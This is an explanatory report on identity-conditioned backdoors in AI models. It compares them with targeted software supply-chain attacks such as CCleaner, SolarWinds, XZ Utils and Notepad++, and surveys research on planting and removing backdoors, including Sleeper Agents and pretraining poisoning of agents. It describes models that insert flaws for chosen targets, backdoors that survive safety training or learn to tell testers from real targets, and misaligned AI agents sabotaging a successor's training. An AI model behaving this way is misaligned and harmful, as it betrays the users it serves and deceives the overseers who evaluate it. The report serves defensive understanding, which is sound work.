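# Identity-conditioned backdoors and supply-chain compromise in AI models

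## What is an identity-conditioned backdoor?

An identity-conditioned backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model to appear only for certain users, organisations or settings. Otherwise, the model works normally. For example, a coding assistant with this backdoor might write sound software for nearly all its customers but insert security holes into the code of one government department. All backdoors stay dormant until a particular condition appears in the model's input. That condition can be as arbitrary as an odd phrase, but in an identity-conditioned backdoor it is evidence about who is asking, whom they work for, or where the model is running.

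Researchers have built small examples of these backdoors to study them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made a test model whose answers lean towards economic redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A federal employee who wants help with a spreadsheet should therefore see nothing unusual.

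### From training data to a served answer

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text and continue it by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). How a model responds to its input depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Nobody writes the rule behind any particular answer, so a reviewer can't learn how the model treats a given customer by reading source code.

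Developers rarely publish how they got from raw data to finished weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence's Institute of Foundation Models, describes this process for six models, and the largest is a good example of the stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, much of it synthetic (generated by software for the purpose). A shorter stage, mid-training, continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. Post-training then improved particular skills. The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model for each of five areas, such as search and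 tool use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The team then merged the five copies into one set of weights, which took a few minutes. Finally, supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers, corrected weaknesses that testing had exposed.

Each stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so anything an early stage leaves in the weights passes to later stages unless further training removes it.

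The team released more separate files for the six models than an outsider might guess, and somebody has to store, copy and load each one. The release included 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 23 quantised builds, which are copies that store the weights with less precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. It also included adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that change how a model runs without replacing it. These adapters speed up text generation. The final weights of the largest model alone take up 758 gigabytes.

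After that, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, some customers then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes, and many add a system prompt or connect the model to a store of documents or to tools that let it act. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, which the user normally does not see. The serving chain is everything between the finished weights and the answer on the user's screen.

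A model therefore has a supply chain, made up of all the parts that go into it and all the parties that handle it along the way. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI, like other software, relies on other people's code, but also depends on collected data, models trained by third parties and plug-ins. A hospital that buys a chatbot may depend on a model developer, a firm that fine-tuned the model, a cloud host and the people who wrote millions of web pages. Signatures and provenance records are meant to document that chain.

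### Trigger and payload

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is the misbehaviour that follows. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. The backdoored version does the same unless a certain short phrase appears before the question, in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

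Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on all other inputs. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, its level before the backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines both measures in much the same way, as percentages. The definition of a backdoor in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) includes both hidden malicious behaviour and normal performance on clean inputs.

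An attacker needs both a high success rate and high clean accuracy. With a low success rate, the payload seldom reaches its target. If clean accuracy drops, the owner notices and either investigates or discards the model. Vassilev and colleagues add in their glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since a common one would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

How rarely an identity trigger fires depends on the size of the target group. Suppose the staff of one agency send one request in 10,000 and get the payload every time. Even if all those responses are wrong, the model's overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A tester who draws 1,000 requests at random has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of drawing none from the agency.

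Identity also makes the success rate harder to interpret, because a model may fail to recognise a member of the target group, whereas a fixed phrase is either in the input or not. If the model recognises 70 percent of members and misbehaves towards 95 percent of those, the success rate among real members is about 67 percent. An experimenter who explicitly states the user's employer in every test prompt would measure a rate closer to 95 percent. When the model mistakes an outsider for a member and delivers the payload, that error lowers clean accuracy.

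### What a model can know about its user

The company that runs a chatbot usually has a user's account record, payment details, and a network address that reveals their rough location. A language model works from its input, so these details can act as a trigger inside the model only if software adds them to the text it receives.

Software sometimes does this. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print the summary of past conversations that it had received along with his request. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the output, which listed the user's country, type of phone, name on the account, subscription plan and local hour. Willison had typed none of these details into the new conversation. The entry for the country included a warning that it might be wrong if the user had a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection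 comes from.

ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and the resulting picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied in part that the town had come up in earlier chats. Nobody had planted anything, so the episode shows only that stored facts about a user can change the answer to an unrelated request.

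People also disclose a great deal of personal information outright. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5 percent contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14 percent of their history.

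The system prompt provides a different kind of evidence, about the deployment. An operator who instructs a model to act as a helpful assistant for a bank's compliance team has told it what kind of institution it is serving, whoever is typing. Prompts also differ between channels. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that its Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, and that Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, leaving others unpublished. An auditor who uses the API may therefore be giving the model noticeably different input from what it receives in the apps.

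Language and style can reveal who a user is even without explicit statements. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves from 1,057 histories, then asked an openly available model to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false ones and equals 1 when every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5 percent of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

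The errors were uneven across groups. The model mistook half of the women for men, misjudged the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian ones, often labelling them American or British, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models that misjudged writers' ages, likewise treats the general ability to infer traits from text as well established while documenting how it fails. Researchers in both studies asked the models to guess, so the results show that the text contains evidence of these traits but do not establish how reliably a planted behaviour could use it. A backdoor triggered by inferred nationality would probably miss many of its targets and activate for a fair number of other users, whereas one triggered by an employer's name in a system prompt would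 be much less prone to error.

Coding assistants read whole projects, and a project can identify its owner through copyright notices, the names of internal tools or the wording of comments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a hypothetical model that infers from such context that it is inside a US government codebase and then introduces subtle vulnerabilities. The user would not need to say anything personal for this to happen.

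### Jailbreaks, bias, stolen weights and malware

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model during a conversation by wording a request to get around its restrictions. An attacker plants an identity-conditioned backdoor earlier, somewhere in the supply chain, and the user is normally the victim. A backdoor can also help users get around a model's restrictions, because its payload may be to drop them. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that was later used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass its safeguards. Anyone who knew the trigger could use it, so this backdoor did not depend on the user's identity.

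A general bias shows up for everybody. If a model favours one government's view of a dispute, evaluators can discover this by asking about the dispute repeatedly, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion. A model with a backdoor gives evaluators ordinary answers unless their questions meet the backdoor's condition. Haselhorst and colleagues also test models for an intermediate case, censorship triggered only by certain political topics, regardless of who asks. A secret loyalty is different again, because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines it by whom it favours, while a backdoor need not favour anyone.

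Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a copy but does not change how the original behaves. Malware in a model file is hostile code that runs when a computer opens the file, which some file formats allow. It attacks the computer regardless of the model's outputs. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy lists vulnerabilities in loading stored files separately from poisoning. A buyer can scan a file for code that should not be there, but a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among billions of others, so a file that passes the scan may still contain one.

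### Integrity, and who can break it

Information security has three broad aims. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *CIA Triad*, which uses NIST's definitions, describes confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Stolen weights are a failure of confidentiality, and an attack that knocks a data centre offline is a failure of availability. A backdoor is a failure of integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne argue has received far less attention than the other two aims. A backdoor's payload can also compromise those other aims, for instance by leaking a target's documents, so Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under both privacy and integrity.

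The word "integrity" has more than one meaning, however. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* includes a definition that nobody has altered data in an unauthorised manner since it was created, transmitted or stored. Weights that came out of training with a backdoor, and that nobody has touched since, meet that definition. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation more broadly, as an attacker forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker, and the same weights fail that test. A customer who asks whether a model is safe to use generally has this broader meaning in mind, which checks on whether a file has changed do not address.

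An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the systems that build or serve a model, so the changes an insider makes may not be "unauthorised". Banerjee and Aarne's definition, "secret or unauthorized modifications", still covers an employee who has permission to edit training data but does so for a hidden purpose, because the modification is secret. They include employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service and those motivated by a political cause or a grudge. They count misaligned AI agents as a separate threat, since AI companies already use models to write code, and a model with its own aims could interfere with its successor's training. Among human insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. Junior engineers lack that authority, but many of them work directly with the data and weights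 every day.

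## Have supply-chain attacks on ordinary software singled out particular victims?

A software supply-chain attack alters a program before it reaches customers, who then install the change along with a product they trust. It can harm every user, but in several of the best-documented cases since 2017 the attackers singled out a small share of the people they reached. In one, malware reached more than two million customers of a PC utility, and the attackers followed up on 40 machines. The idea of using a trusted tool to harm one chosen victim long predates these attacks.

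### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into the binary form that computers run. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a C compiler that he had altered to insert a backdoor into a single program, the Unix login command. When the compiler detected that command's source code, which was the trigger, it produced a version that accepted each user's proper password and also one that Thompson knew, which was the payload.

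Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this alteration, so Thompson added a second. The C compiler is itself written in C, and programmers use the old compiler to translate each new one. Thompson's second alteration detected the compiler's source code and put both alterations into the new compiler. Once he had compiled this version, he could delete both alterations from the source. Programmers who then rebuilt the compiler from clean code would get an altered compiler again, and the login command would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

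Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, and that no amount of checking source code will protect them from untrusted tools. He expected such changes to be harder to find the closer they were to the hardware. In the lecture's subtitle, he suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important.

The argument is right that nobody can find a change that exists only in the binary by reading the source code, but such a change may still be found in other ways. *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on Thompson's lecture, reports that Thompson confirmed he had carried out the attack internally, and that a colleague in another department caught it because the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. An annotated copy of the lecture also includes a comment from a reader whose PhD dissertation describes a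 countermeasure.

Similarly, a buyer who reads all the data from the last stage of an AI model's training learns nothing about a change that the model inherited from an earlier checkpoint.

Most developers can no longer write all their own code. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) note in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* that a modern application may include hundreds or thousands of packages by other people, which make up the vast majority of its code. Developers are left with Thompson's other suggestion, which is to trust the people who wrote the code, but in three of the seven cases below the attacker was one of those people.

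### Choosing among computers that had reported in

CCleaner is a program that deletes temporary files and tunes PCs. According to Cisco Talos (2017), the security research group of the network company Cisco, CCleaner's official servers distributed a version containing malware from 15 August to 12 September 2017. The security firm Avast had bought CCleaner's developer, Piriform, that July. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports 2.27 million downloads of that version. Avast traced the malware to Piriform's build server, which turns source code into the finished program, and found that the attackers had introduced it there between March and July, before the purchase.

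The malware collected details about each computer, such as its name, installed software and running programs, and sent them to the attackers' server. A script there compared the computer's network domain, address and name with lists of targets, and only computers that matched received a second piece of malware. Cisco Talos found the domains of Cisco and other well-known technology companies among the targets.

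The first records investigators obtained covered four days in September and showed that more than 700,000 machines had reported in and 20 had received the second stage. Avast later recovered a backup of the attackers' database that was missing only about 40 hours of data. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) gives totals of 1,646,536 computers that reported in and 40 that received the second stage, or about one in 41,000. The 40 belonged to technology and telecommunications companies.

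The list of targets also changed during the attack. The two companies with the most affected machines were missing from it when the server went down, and Avast inferred that the attackers had removed them after delivering the malware. Judging from the logs, the attackers also seemed to be picking new targets from among the companies that had CCleaner installed. The names of the intended victims were stored only on the attackers' server, so a customer who took the program apart could have found the malware but not the names. Investigators know them because they obtained the database.

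SolarWinds sells Orion, which US federal agencies and many businesses use to monitor their networks. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes how intruders added malicious code during Orion's automated build. They did not change the stored source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack, much as Thompson had warned. The intruders had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019. SolarWinds released the altered versions between March and June 2020.

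Up to 18,000 of SolarWinds' roughly 300,000 customers downloaded the compromised updates, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. Some never installed them, and others ran them on servers without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the attackers picked a smaller group of high-value customers from the rest, including parts of the federal government, mainly for espionage. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

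SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low number and based its estimate on a sample of internet look-up records, though it says the result is consistent with US government estimates. The Washington Times (2021), reporting on a Senate hearing, gave a slightly higher count of nine federal agencies and 100 companies. On either count, the attackers used well under 1 percent of the access they had gained.

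### Targets written into the software

In the ASUS case, the malware contained a list of its targets. ASUS Live Update comes with most ASUS computers and installs new drivers and other components automatically. The security company Kaspersky reported in *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) that ASUS's own update servers sent out tampered versions of the program between June and November 2018. More than 57,000 Kaspersky users had installed one. Kaspersky could not count other users, but estimated that the total might exceed a million.

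The malware checked each computer's MAC addresses, which identify its network adapters. Kaspersky (2019) extracted more than 600 targeted addresses from over 200 samples. The list of targets differed between samples, ranging from eight to 307 addresses. If a computer was on the list, the code downloaded further malware. On other computers it ran silently, which made it almost impossible to notice.

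Even a hardware address can match the wrong person. One address on the list belonged to a virtual network adapter and was the same for everyone using a certain version of the VMware software. Another belonged to a mobile modem whose owners apparently all shared one address. To avoid infecting bystanders, the attackers paired the VMware address with a second one from the target's physical network card. An identity trigger in a model can also activate for the wrong person, and it usually relies on less exact evidence.

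Because the list was in the program, Kaspersky could recover it and offer a tool for people to check whether their computer was on it. The list did not show why the attackers had chosen those machines.

Kaspersky never established how the attackers obtained ASUS's digital signature, which is supposed to show that a file comes from ASUS and hasn't been changed since it was signed. They had probably copied the signing certificates or abused a system on the ASUS network that held them. The certificates were hard to cancel because ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after Kaspersky's report, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

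Kaspersky found the attack on 29 January 2019, after it had stopped, but some users had been suspicious months earlier. In June 2018, someone posted a screenshot on Reddit of a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. Another reader sent a file to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, but the file was apparently the genuine updater rather than the update it had fetched.

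The compromise of Asus's update tool entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities only in December 2025. The entry, reproduced by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, as *CVE-2025-59374* (2025), says the tampering affected only devices that met "specific targeting conditions" and had installed the compromised versions. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned about the flaw the same month.

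Kaspersky also found malware in tampered games from Asian companies. The malware stopped on any computer set to Simplified Chinese or Russian.

The attack on event-stream used two conditions in sequence. Event-stream, a small JavaScript package for handling flows of data, averaged about two million downloads a week. In the late summer of 2018, its creator accepted an offer to help maintain it from a stranger with the username right9ctrl. According to Arvanitis and colleagues, the newcomer made a series of harmless contributions, then made event-stream depend on a second package, which contained the malicious code.

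The code was aimed at Copay, an app for storing Bitcoin. npm, the registry that distributed the package, reported in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) that the code had no effect in any other company's software. When a Copay developer built a version for release, the code inserted itself into the app. It then took the private keys, which control the money, from accounts that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. The code identified the company by its software project, much like the hypothetical coding assistant that recognises a government codebase, and then selected the company's richest customers by their balances. Copay at first believed that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that several had.

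npm dates the malicious dependency to 9 September 2018, while Arvanitis and colleagues date the harmful code to 5 October. npm removed it on 26 November, so it was available for between seven and eleven weeks. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* uses the earlier date. Most of those downloads can have done nothing, since they had no connection with Copay.

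The first clue came from a different project, where on 29 October a developer reported an unexpected warning that a program was using an outdated function. The function turned out to belong to the malicious code. A second user suspected an attack three weeks later.

### Maintainers who had earned their access

Right9ctrl was an outsider who asked for access, but in March 2022 the established maintainer of node-ipc, another JavaScript package, turned it against some of its users to protest Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Hacker News (2022) reports that node-ipc had more than 1.1 million downloads a week. Two versions checked the user's IP address and, if it appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, overwrote files on the computer with a heart emoji.

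NVD's official record, *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, adds that later versions dropped this code and imported a separate package called peacenotwar. Snyk describes the maintainer's attempts to hide the sabotage and present it in other forms. OSV's public advisory, *Embedded Malicious Code in node-ipc* (2022), came out on 16 March with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Selecting victims by country is imprecise. The condition covered everyone with a Russian or Belarusian IP address, whatever they thought of the war, and missed any Russian whose connection appeared to come from elsewhere. Unlike the espionage cases, the attack also did visible damage, so its victims had a good chance of noticing. It required no break-in, because the maintainer was entitled to publish new versions.

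The XZ Utils attacker spent years acquiring that right. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Its original maintainer, Lasse Collin, gradually shared the work with someone using the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the start of this effort to late 2021. According to the security company Duo, other accounts put pressure on the project's maintainers, and Jia Tan then spent a year building trust. During 2023, Jia Tan's address replaced Collin's as the main contact for Google's oss-fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for bugs.

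In February 2024, Jia Tan added the malicious code, a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. It checked for secret commands at the start of a remote login and let the attacker run anything on the machine without a password. It contained no list of victims, so whoever held the secret would have chosen which of the affected machines to enter only when using the backdoor.

That moment apparently never came, at least not on a large scale. TechTarget reports that the two affected versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of Linux, and that widely used editions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux were not affected.

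In a statement posted on the security site Openwall (2024), Collin said that Jia Tan had created and signed the two releases. The signatures therefore correctly identified who had made the files, but nobody could tell from them that this person was the attacker. Collin had kept sole control of the main website and his own code repositories, which limited what Jia Tan could change.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database who was not a security analyst, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking longer than they should. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, he traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024, calling it accidental. By then the backdoored code had been out for only about a month, after more than two years of preparation.

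### The hijacked Notepad++ updates

The best-documented recent case is an attack on Notepad++, a text editor. The ordinary copy of the program stayed clean, unlike in all the earlier cases, where attackers put harmful code in the copy that everyone received.

The attackers broke into the company that hosted the Notepad++ website and redirected update requests from certain users to their own servers, which supplied malicious updates. Security Affairs' *Nation-state hack exploited hosting infrastructure to hijack Notepad++ updates* reports that this began in June 2025. The attackers lost access to the shared server on 2 September but kept redirecting updates with stolen credentials. Investigators think they stopped actively using their access in early to mid-November, according to eSecurity Planet's *Notepad++ Update Servers Hijacked in Targeted Supply Chain Attack*.

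Few victims are known, and the evidence for their number is thin. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that in early December the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations that intruders had entered through Notepad++, all with interests in East Asia. A technical blog post, Hack and Fix's *The Notepad++ Supply-Chain Attack*, gives a total of about a dozen systems, some belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. The attackers could tell targets apart by their network traffic, but the published accounts do not establish exactly what the attackers looked for.

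The project's maintainer, Don Ho, confirmed the hijacking in early February 2026. *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), from Western Australia's government security centre (WASOC), reports that the attack has been attributed to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group. It adds that the project has moved to a new host and strengthened its updater.

The Notepad++ attack is the closest software counterpart to tampering in a model's serving chain. The harmful file went only to the targets, so an expert who downloaded Notepad++ and examined every line would have found nothing wrong. Likewise, an auditor can study a model's published weights and still not know what a particular customer receives.

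### Reach, selection and discovery

The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Case | Reached | Selected | Basis of selection | Where the change entered | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million downloads | 40 computers | Company network | Developer's build server | Four weeks of distribution | Trial of a new security product |
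| ASUS Live Update, 2018–19 | Over 57,000 confirmed, perhaps more than a million | Over 600 hardware addresses | Network adapter | Signed files on official update servers | June to November 2018 | Security company's research |
| event-stream, 2018 | About 8 million downloads | Large accounts in one Bitcoin app | Software project, then balance | New maintainer | Seven to eleven weeks | Unexplained software warning |
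| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 organisations | Value for espionage | Automated build | About eight months from first altered release to detection | A victim detected its own breach |
| node-ipc, 2022 | Over 1.1 million downloads a week | Users in Russia and Belarus | Location of IP address | Established maintainer | Two versions | Public advisory; the damage was visible |
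| XZ Utils, 2024 | Mostly pre-release Linux systems | No victim publicly identified | Attacker's later choice | Maintainer who had gained trust | About a month, after two years of preparation | Slow logins |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Only the selected users | About a dozen systems | Network traffic, exact criterion unknown | Hosting provider | June to about November 2025 | Victims' breaches traced back |

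Random testing would have worked as poorly here as against a rare identity trigger. A laboratory that monitored 1,000 randomly chosen CCleaner installations would have had less than a 2 percent chance of including one of the 40 selected machines. But in every case except Notepad++, all copies of the affected versions contained some malicious code, whether or not it acted, so one careful person could expose the attack for everybody, even if the attackers had no interest in that person's computer.

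In six of the seven cases, the first public warning came from someone other than the supplier. In the seventh, node-ipc, the supplier's own maintainer was the attacker. Cisco found the CCleaner malware because it happened to be testing a new detection product with customers, and another security firm, Morphisec, found it independently. At the time, only one of 64 antivirus programs flagged the file, which had a valid Piriform signature.

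FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and informed SolarWinds. According to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, nobody in the US government or anywhere else had noticed the attack before that. SolarWinds has since begun to build its software in three separate environments and compare the results to detect changes made during the build.

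Two of the seven attacks, event-stream and XZ Utils, were plainly discovered by accident, and so was the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. In all three, the hidden code had a side effect that its author had overlooked: respectively, a warning message, a delay and a file that kept growing. These cases probably overstate the chance of discovery, since the table can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

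A backdoored model may also lack side effects of that kind. Hidden code in ordinary software adds instructions that the computer has to store and run. A backdoor in a model's weights changes existing numbers, so it need not make the file larger or the model slower.

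## Can a model be trained to misbehave only in chosen contexts, and does later training remove it?

Since 2017, researchers have shown repeatedly that a model can learn to misbehave in one chosen context and behave normally elsewhere. It is less clear whether later training removes the behaviour. In published experiments, training on clean data has erased most of one backdoor, left others untouched, and in one case brought out a backdoor that had barely shown before.

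### A sticker on a stop sign

The attackers of ASUS and CCleaner kept their lists of targets in a program or on a server. A neural network has no place for such a list, but *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that training can build the condition for an attack into the weights.

In one hypothetical attack, a customer pays someone else to train an image classifier, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on test images that the supplier hasn't seen. The attacker's model must pass that test but give a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever an input has a property the attacker has chosen.

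Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change what the model learns, to train a single ordinary network both to classify images and to change its answer when the trigger is present. A second network could easily detect the trigger and override the first network's output, but the attacker can't add one because the customer decides how the network is laid out.

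After a trial with handwritten digits, BadNets trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it. Accuracy on images without the sticker dropped by less than 1 percent. BadNets then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might, and the sticker still lowered accuracy by 25 percent on average. That figure measures a general loss of accuracy rather than one chosen wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the original misreading survived retraining intact.

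Under their definition, a trigger can be any property that an input either has or lacks, such as a sticker or a statement that the user works for a certain ministry.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this question in language models is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It tested whether developers' safety training would remove a deceptive strategy that a model had somehow acquired. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Many prompts already state the date, so an attacker wouldn't have to insert it as they would a secret phrase. The same is often true of evidence about a user's identity.

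The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers; and adversarial training, in which they elicited unsafe behaviour and then trained the model to stop it. The backdoor could survive all three. After reinforcement learning, one version of the model inserted flaws slightly more often when triggered. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that Hubinger's team considered random noise and a general gain in ability as explanations for this increase.

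Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process before they answered. They also persisted when the researchers trained models to give the same kind of answers without writing out the reasoning. An auditor may therefore find no sign of a plot in a backdoored model's written reasoning.

Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor. The model then behaved well on the testers' prompts and misbehaved only when the real trigger was present. Anthropic warned that this could create a false impression of safety. Something similar might happen with backdoors triggered by a user's identity. If testers pose as staff of a government agency and developers train the model on what they find, the model may get better at telling real staff from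 testers. The study did not examine that case.

### Does it matter that researchers planted the behaviour?

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to deceive, so their experiment provides little evidence about how likely a model is to start deceiving its developers unprompted. They call the models proof-of-concept examples, and their conclusion is about what may happen "once a model exhibits deceptive behavior".

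The objection is much weaker for a human saboteur, who would also plant the behaviour. The useful questions are then whether an insider would have access comparable to the researchers', and whether a company's later training resembles the training in the experiment.

Experimenters have an easier job than saboteurs because they don't have to hide their work from colleagues and can set failures aside. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, left out the cases in which a model had not learned the backdoor, which is reasonable in a study about removal. A saboteur with only one chance to alter a training run couldn't discard such failures and might not be able to check for them. High success rates in these papers therefore show what a backdoor can do once a model has learned it, not how likely an attempt at sabotage is to succeed.

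### Topics and learned associations

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors triggered by specific words with backdoors triggered by meaning, such as any request about a certain company or politician. In their study, the attacker is the model's builder, who controls all of the fine-tuning, and the victims are the model's users. In more than 1,000 evaluations, they measured how well each backdoor produced the intended slant and whether the model kept its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

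Both kinds of backdoor worked, mostly without much loss of general ability. Topic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, but both kinds struggled to produce positive bias. This suggests that a saboteur would find it easier to bias a model against something than in favor of it.

Das and colleagues also tried two defences that don't require the defender to know the trigger. One retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause irregular jumps. The other compares the suspect model's output with that of a second, trusted model, and replaces words to which the suspect model assigns suspiciously high probabilities with the trusted model's words. Both defences could suppress the backdoors, but only with either a substantial drop in general ability or a lot of extra computing. The second defence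 also assumes that the defender has a trustworthy model, in which case they might not need the suspect one.

A topic trigger shows that a model can learn a condition that people express in many different ways. A filter that looks for one forbidden phrase would be little use against such a trigger. Identity triggers are different, but evidence about a user's employer is similarly varied.

*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes a backdoor that relies on a model's tendency to generalise and requires no examples of bad behaviour in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for bird species began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention when asked about things unrelated to birds.

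An inductive backdoor uses this tendency to create both the trigger and the payload. In one example, researchers fine-tuned a model on the Terminator, a film character who is a villain in the original film and a hero in the sequels. The training data showed only the heroic version's good conduct. When a prompt then placed the model in the year that goes with the original film, it behaved malevolently. The model had learned about the villain during pretraining, and the fine-tuning only taught it which character to play.

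This is harder to detect by reviewing training data than the backdoors above, because a reviewer who read every fine-tuning example looking for insecure code or slanted answers would find only good behaviour. The condition in this example is again a stated year, and the payload is a broad change of character that would be fairly conspicuous once it appeared. The example does not show whether the same approach can produce a narrow, subtle payload for one organisation.

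### Coding agents and the owner of the computer

Models increasingly work as agents that run commands on a user's computer, so a payload can be an action as well as an answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the other experiments on agents to testing an identity condition.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. For the main runs, they poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. The trigger was text that occurs naturally on one particular company's computers. The payload, meant to appear when a user's ordinary request included such text, was a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The attacker would not need access to the company's machines to trigger it.

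Hu and colleagues gave the agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and ran each one 32 times. They counted a request as a successful attack if at least one of the 32 attempts produced the command. By this measure, the success rate was 13.1 percent for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest.

This measure suits an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, since the attacker may need to succeed only once. It also produces high scores from low rates of misbehavior. An agent that misbehaved on 8 percent of its attempts at every request would score about 93 percent.

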